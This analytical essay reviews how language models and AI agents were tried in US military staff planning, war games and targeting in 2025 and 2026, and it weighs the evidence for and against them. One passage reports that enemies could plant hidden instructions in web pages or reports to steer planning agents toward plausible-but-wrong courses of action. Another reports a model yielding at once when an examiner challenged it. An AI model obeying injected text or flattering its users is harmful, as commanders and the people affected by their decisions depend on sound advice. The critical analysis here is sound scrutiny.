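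To compare the designs, the team loaded more than 200 texts into Scale AI's Donovan. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini then worked out the designs from the writings of three social theorists, listed their strengths and weaknesses, and assessed how each would cope with three Chinese campaigns. Groups of about ten experienced officers discussed the results in three workshops, but the three models produced the scores.

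| Staff design | Blockade | Firepower strike | Landing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer write that the Adaptive Staff scored highest "across all models and scenarios", but the Relational Staff scored higher in the landing scenario. The Adaptive Staff's overall score also seems to be wrong, since its three campaign scores average 4.23. The other two designs' overall scores match their averages. Using 4.23 doesn't change the ranking.

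A bigger problem is that nobody ran a staff of any kind. Language models scored written designs that language models had helped to write. The differences were statistically significant, but that only means the models scored the designs fairly consistently when asked repeatedly. They did not score the existing staff system, so the study cannot support the finding that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster than larger legacy organizations". Less than a year earlier, Jensen had written that language models lacked strategic reasoning. Models had improved since, but the report needed to show that they could now judge which headquarters would best resist an invasion. The authors do call the results "only illustrative".

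The risks Jensen and Strohmeyer list are more convincing than the scores. An enemy could feed the agents false data. Officers could be overwhelmed by options, or either trust the machine blindly or ignore it. Skilled switchers would be so few that China might try to blackmail or kill them. Jensen and Strohmeyer also recall the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and accept that early in a blockade a human switcher might prevent an escalation that a faster staff would miss.

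They also admit that agents could deprive a staff of "the value gained through the painful planning process". Officers who have worked out for themselves why an option fails are better able to improvise when the plan breaks down. Writers at the Army War College have since raised their own objection to agent-run staffs.

The report's main recommendation is a series of war games that would pit different staff designs against the same threats, building on the Global Information Dominance Experiments. Strohmeyer used to direct those experiments at the office that paid for the study, and the study used software made by his new employer. Even so, the recommendation is sound, and the weak scores are a good argument for it. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed that office the "Super Intelligence Office" and said that its mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief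 AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

There is no clear sign that Jensen has revised the case since. His later commentaries in CSIS's *Next Army* series include "The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI", written with Jake Kwon in November 2025, and "Why the Army Needs Deception Groups", from January 2026.

### What Scale AI built and sold

Scale AI was developing similar products. In November 2024 it launched Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted for military users, who could question it much as the students had questioned Hermes. Thunderforge, a prototype planning system, is more ambitious. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead the project, as Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported. Anduril and Microsoft joined as partners, and the first users were to be the American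 commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The contract's value was not public, according to Defense One (2025). Scale AI promised that the agents would work "always under human oversight".

Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), which Tadross and his colleague Jared Jonker introduced in January, explains how the system is supposed to work. A planner types a request in ordinary English. AI agents then set up and run an existing military simulator, summarise the results, and can change the inputs and run it again. One of the first simulators is SAFE-SiM, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which models missions from the sea floor to space. Running such simulators normally requires specialists and can take days, so staffs often skip them in a crisis.

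This is the best argument for agents in the authors' later work. Jensen and Tadross conceded in their 2023 article that language models handle distances and counting poorly, and here the simulator does the arithmetic. But the agent still has to set up the simulation correctly, and a planner is less likely than a specialist to notice a mistake in the setup.

Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reported that Indo-Pacific Command planned to use its Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. Testing was under way at both commands in January 2026. By that autumn, Scale AI was promising on the sponsored page for its *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%".

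*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense item about the same e-book, gives a narrower result. An unnamed "leading defense research organization" found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work at least as good. Mission analysis is one of seven steps in joint planning, so the advertisement overstates the finding. The use of control groups improves on the Hermes trial, but outsiders cannot tell how reliable the figure is without knowing who ran the test, how many teams took part or how the judges measured quality.

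In May 2026 the Pentagon awarded Scale AI a $500 million contract for sifting data and supporting decisions, five times the size of a deal from the previous September, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Tadross called it "proof that the department is eager to adopt this technology", though that demand does not prove that the technology improves plans.

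### "A clever junior staffer"

In their January 2026 paper, Tadross and Jonker write that the AI tools that came before agents performed, "at best, like a clever junior staffer", and that language models produced "walls of text" and mostly failed to transform military operations. Less than three years earlier, Tadross had co-written an article about how such models could revolutionize planning. The admission is useful, but it is also a sales pitch, because the company that sold the earlier tools now sells agents.

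Jensen and Tadross want commanders to move from being "in the loop", where they approve each action, to being "on the loop", where they supervise and step in when necessary. Their best examples come from missile defence, where systems such as Patriot already react faster than a person could. Planning is much slower, and by their account a theatre plan can take two years. Agents could reduce that to a week and still leave the commander several days to read the plan.

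The commander would still choose the course of action, but the agents would mostly replace the judgement that staff officers exercise as they draft and discard options. In a companion paper, Scale AI calls the expert judgement of military operators "ultimately the only way" to keep agents reliable and safe, yet officers acquire much of that judgement by drafting options themselves. A story in Military Strategy Magazine depicts one possible outcome, in which a lone duty officer is the "final, fragile firewall" with 30 seconds left.

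Tadross and Jonker take attacks on agents more seriously than the 2025 sequel did. An enemy could hide instructions in a web page or report, and an agent cannot reliably tell information from commands. The agent might then propose a "plausible-but-wrong" course of action that hurried officers approve. They also warn against trusting an agent's step-by-step explanation, because "a convincing rationale can mask manipulation or error". Hawkins and colleagues made much the same point in 2024. This warning contradicts the CSIS study, in which Jensen and Strohmeyer treated intermediate steps as a way to verify the models' decisions.

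The paper contradicts itself on whether AI agents are ready. Tadross and Jonker call agentic systems "ready for immediate use", but they also write that standard measures of AI reliability "remain immature". The sequel had presented war plans that update themselves from live data as close at hand, but Tadross and Jonker write that these were "not yet a capability". They also describe AI as "a cautionary tale of the limits of first mover advantage", because Chinese language models had nearly caught up with American ones. If a lead in the underlying models can shrink that quickly, it is hard to see why a lead in military agents would be permanent.

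Their most useful example is the Pentagon's 2020 test of software for detecting intruders on security cameras. The software matched or beat human guards in bright daylight and full darkness but did badly at dawn and dusk. The instructions therefore allowed half the usual number of guards by day and night but required the full number at dawn and dusk. A planning staff would need the same kind of guidance about which missions and planning steps an agent handles badly. Tadross and Jonker recommend getting it by pitting staffs that use agents against staffs that do not.

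## Trials in staff colleges and use in headquarters, 2025 to 2026

American military colleges had already spent a year trying simpler tools in planning exercises when Tadross and Jonker called for contests between staffs with and without agents. Few of the published accounts of these exercises include a comparison group. Scale AI writes in its paper on wargaming that such work yields "promising pilots, but too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and purchases.

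### Who asked the model, and about what

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College, part of the same university as Jensen's school, ran five planning exercises in the 2024–2025 academic year. In four of them, it gave a small number of students a tool that could run different language models. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) drew lessons from student surveys and the vendor's records of how often students used the tool. One of them taught at the college and the other had graduated from it.

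Students used the tool most during mission analysis, much as the Hermes students had, and less as planning went on. Chapa and Cantu think this is because a team first has to produce many ideas and later narrows them down. The students who kept using it in the later steps reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suggest that these students may have learned to ask better questions by persisting, but it is just as likely that students who got poor answers stopped using it.

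Students also preferred to use the model outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer was much more eager to consult it when his role in the exercise was supply or information planner. He expected its answers to be better on the basics of an unfamiliar field than on the advanced parts of his own. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields, and those who consulted the model often found its answers repeated what they already knew.

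The artillery officer's reasoning was sensible, but it creates a problem for the rule that humans should do the falsifying, because an artilleryman planning supply would struggle to notice a wrong answer about it. A logistics officer would catch the error quickly, and the students often did turn to one another instead of the tool.

Chapa and Cantu think students should overcome this habit. They want planning teams to bring in AI output at set checkpoints, including the first mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action and the assessment of risk. Their evidence doesn't support making that compulsory, because nobody graded the plans to find out whether AI improved them. They write that success "was never measured by whether students developed flawless plans". If the students who asked a colleague planned just as well, the college would gain little by requiring them to use AI.

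Jensen and Tadross's case for training is stronger. They had warned about untrained teams in 2023. Many students started out eager but had little experience with such tools, and they became frustrated when they could not get usable results from their prompts.

### Arithmetic, maps and memory

In late May 2025 the Army War College used Scale AI's Donovan in a week-long war game on a secret-level network. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, describe three faults. When players asked for movement times, Donovan guessed a figure instead of calculating one. It could not reason about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. It also lost track of earlier rounds unless users managed its memory. Jensen and Tadross had cautioned two years earlier that language models handle distances and counting poorly,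 and Donovan, which Tadross's company sells, still had that weakness.

The faults the players found in Donovan remained because of how the Pentagon bought the software. The Global Information Dominance Experiments paid for the licences, but that arrangement did not let the government fund further development, so nobody had money to fix the faults.

Better tools can remove all three faults. A language model can pass arithmetic to an ordinary program, get a route from mapping software and consult a saved record of the last round. The models have also improved greatly since GPT-4o, the 2024 model that Donovan used at the War College that July. In their Modern War Institute article, Barry and Wilcox had already argued for combining language models with exact calculation. They estimated that a talented planner needs several hours to calculate the time, fuel and ammunition needed to move an infantry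 brigade to an objective and set up its positions, and that a combined system would take seconds.

Instructors and students at the Army's Command and General Staff College built something similar for an exercise on 12 November 2025, which they describe in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal. Two groups of 16 officers had spent three days developing courses of action for an Indo-Pacific campaign to break through a powerful enemy's defences and reopen access by sea. They then tested these courses of action with an AI agent built on Vantage, an Army data platform. The article does not name the underlying language model.

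The builders gave the agent the scenario, joint doctrine, guides to the enemy's forces and tables of the odds that a missile would destroy its target. They laid a lettered and numbered grid over the map so the agent could handle positions as text. On each turn, the officers entered every unit's location, task and purpose in a fixed-format spreadsheet. The agent replied with 800 to 1,200 words on losses, new positions, fuel and intelligence. The officers checked each reply for about a minute and corrected it where necessary.

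None of the students had used AI professionally before that academic year. In the reported results, the two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand completed one or two. The AI-enabled groups also identified 40% more risks and branches (alternative plans for when events change). On the sixth turn, the agent flagged a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed. Senior observers thought the final plans were comparable to those of an experienced theatre headquarters.

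These are the most detailed figures any of the colleges has published, but they come from the people who built the system. They do not explain who counted the risks, or whether a trivial risk counted as much as a serious one. Nine turns appears to be the total for both groups, so if the groups played separately, each played four or five. The article also claims that hundreds of random trials within each turn made nine turns equivalent to 900. Repeating the same move shows how much depends on luck, but it doesn't test any other move. The Army's own account, *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), shows that the exercise lasted a single day.

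Even so, the gain in speed is too large to dismiss. Staffs working by hand often have time to test only one version of a plan, and a staff that tests four has more chances to find flaws. The comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the language model rather than from the missile tables, the spreadsheet and the preparation.

The officers also had to correct the agent repeatedly. They made the enemy deadlier when the agent underestimated the size of missile salvoes, stopped supply units from moving without orders, and restated the situation when the conversation exceeded the model's memory. Earlier versions without such safeguards had favoured the American side. The officers could catch this bias because they had the tables to check against.

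A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models at the Army's training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, described the results in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). Each staff section had its own chatbot, prepared with joint, Army and division doctrine. The brigade did not use the chatbots to develop courses of action because, Bell said, the models "don't really understand three-dimensional space".

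The chatbots helped a great deal with the staff work that supports a plan. The brigade could issue a warning order, which tells subordinate units to start preparing, in under half an hour. Battalions finished their defensive orders 72 hours ahead, and the staff had more time for war-gaming. Bell credits the extra time with helping the defence to hold, though no brigade fought the same battle without the tools. His verdict on courses of action applies to the models his staff had that spring, and could change with software that can interpret terrain.

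### "The machine said it was okay"

Some of the problems the War College saw would be harder for an engineer to fix. On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a war game set in the Pacific, and one team had access to Donovan with GPT-4o. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using AI at first. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution.

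According to Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) in *AI Command and Staff*, Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team built its thinking around the plan, an example of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first suggestion. Thirty minutes into play, the team realised that it lacked the resources, but one member still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course.

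The officers noticed the limits that the model missed, but one of them still deferred to it. This is the kind of automation bias Rivera and colleagues had feared. A stronger model, or one connected to a list of available forces, might have noticed the limits. But a better model will not necessarily reduce the bias, because people may defer more readily to a tool that is usually right.

Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before they ask a model about it. This conflicts with Chapa and Cantu's proposal to require AI output from the first mission analysis onward. Wilcox and Metcalf's order seems better, because a team that has written its own rough draft can compare it with the model's. But the temptation to skip the draft is strong. A division operations officer told Barry and Wilcox that short-handed or inexperienced staffs often find it easier "to edit than create".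 A college could easily test which order works better by having half its teams draft first and the other half prompt first.

The War College's other example is less convincing. On 1 July 2025 trainee Army strategists used Donovan to help write a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. They left Taiwan out, and Donovan's output never mentioned it. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned the island. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that language models cannot reason abductively, a claim Hunter and Bowen had made about machine learning in general.

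Taiwan is a poor test of that claim, because it is one of the most familiar subjects in writing about China and the American military, and bringing it up required no unprecedented idea. Nobody had asked about it, and neither Donovan nor the students mentioned it. Wilcox and Metcalf write that no amount of prompting will produce unforeseen insights from a limited model, but they do not describe anyone asking Donovan what the students had overlooked.

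The episode shows that a team should not count on a model to point out what is missing without being asked. The students' final proposal was also far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, which is some evidence against anchoring, at least among these students.

Wilcox and Metcalf fairly call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", since it consists of two episodes with one product, whose model is now badly out of date. The War College itself produced evidence of progress within a year. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave four newer models the college's oral examination, in which faculty question senior officers on strategy. All four passed without seeing the course materials. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged an A and the other three a B+.

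The eight examiners knew they were questioning machines, and the examination tests knowledge and argument, not the ability to plan. The models' tendency to give way when challenged still matters for planners. When an examiner questioned a planning error, Claude replied at once, "Of course. You're right." An officer may trust such a model and anchor on its answer, or argue with it and win, without testing the plan in either case. This makes the Socratic questioning that Jensen recommended less effective, although developers can train models to hold their ground and have released stronger models since.

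Wilcox and Metcalf use these trials to argue against staffs run by AI agents, and they cite Jensen and Strohmeyer's study of staff designs among the proposals they doubt. Part of their objection is that an agent would string together tasks that the same models could not yet do reliably one at a time. This was a good argument about Donovan in 2025, but it weakens as models improve, and they accept that the technology had already advanced.

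Wilcox and Metcalf also want staff officers to "own" a problem, because a person will brief the plan and answer for the consequences. Officers who find they no longer understand the plan should stop and work without the machine until they do. Commanders already approve a lot of staff work they have not followed in detail, so delegation alone cannot be the trouble. But a commander can ask the officer who did the work why the team rejected an option. That conversation is much less useful if agents rejected the option and no officer followed the reasoning.

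### Plans that avoid a choice

Planners at U.S. Forces Japan used language models in live campaign planning. They worked mostly on classified networks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which they reached through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and command. They also experimented with Ask Sage, a service that offers models from several companies. Denzel (2026), a Marine who was one of the planners, draws lessons from this work in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* and argues that the main danger is a plan whose flaws are not obvious.

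In his view, the hardest part of planning a campaign is deciding which aim to compromise when there aren't enough resources for all of them. More data won't settle this, because it depends on which risks a commander is willing to accept and answer for. Suppose a headquarters has to defend its bases, reassure an ally and evacuate civilians, all with the same transport aircraft. A language model can quickly write a plan with three well-argued objectives of equal weight. The plan will seem complete, and the staff may brief it before anyone has decided which objective gets the aircraft.

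Staffs wrote evasive plans long before AI, but drafting was slow and forced planners to spend time on the conflicts. Denzel says he has seen staffs treat a coherent recommendation from a model as a substitute for a decision.

As a remedy, he proposes that planners use the same speed to have the model produce several different framings of the problem, work out where each one fails, and show the commander the failures along with the proposals. At U.S. Forces Japan, the models produced a series of tidy accounts of the command's purpose. Each failed at a different point, usually because it put one of the command's roles above another. The planners concluded that no single account would fit, and recommended that the commander accept three roles, each with its own missions and functions.

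This is useful advice, and it should also help with anchoring, since a team with four rival drafts has less reason to cling to the first. But the example fits the argument awkwardly, because Denzel wants commanders to put one purpose above others, and this commander was advised against ranking the three roles. Denzel replies that keeping the roles separate let the commander set priorities within each, but this stops working when two roles need the same people in the same week.

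He also calls the problem structural and says that better data and tighter prompts cannot fix it, which is only partly right. A planner can tell a model to name a main effort and list what the plan would sacrifice for it, and a capable model will do so. Better prompting can therefore remove much of the blandness, but it cannot give the model the authority to accept the losses. The staff still has to ask a commander to make that choice. Denzel's evidence is one participant's account, with no human-written plans for comparison, but it comes from a working headquarters rather than an exercise to which an instructor already had the answer.

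### Target lists in the Iran war

In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the reported uses of language models mostly concerned choosing and striking targets, a much narrower job than planning a campaign. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders could use Maven with Claude to list targets by type and rank them by importance, and Maven also generated "courses of action" that covered details such as the direction of an attack and the weapons to use. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes a smaller role for Claude, as an interface that linked Maven's other components and did not itself recommend targets. A Pentagon official later stated under oath that Maven also used xAI's Grok, according to SpaceWar's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. On the first day of the war, an American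 strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. American press reports summarised in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) said that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI, and that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. That points to automation bias, though Maven contains much besides language models and the reports do not single them out. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems do not address how strikes will achieve the aim of the war, which a campaign plan has to explain. American forces hit 13,000 targets in about a month. By July their commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces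 in the region.
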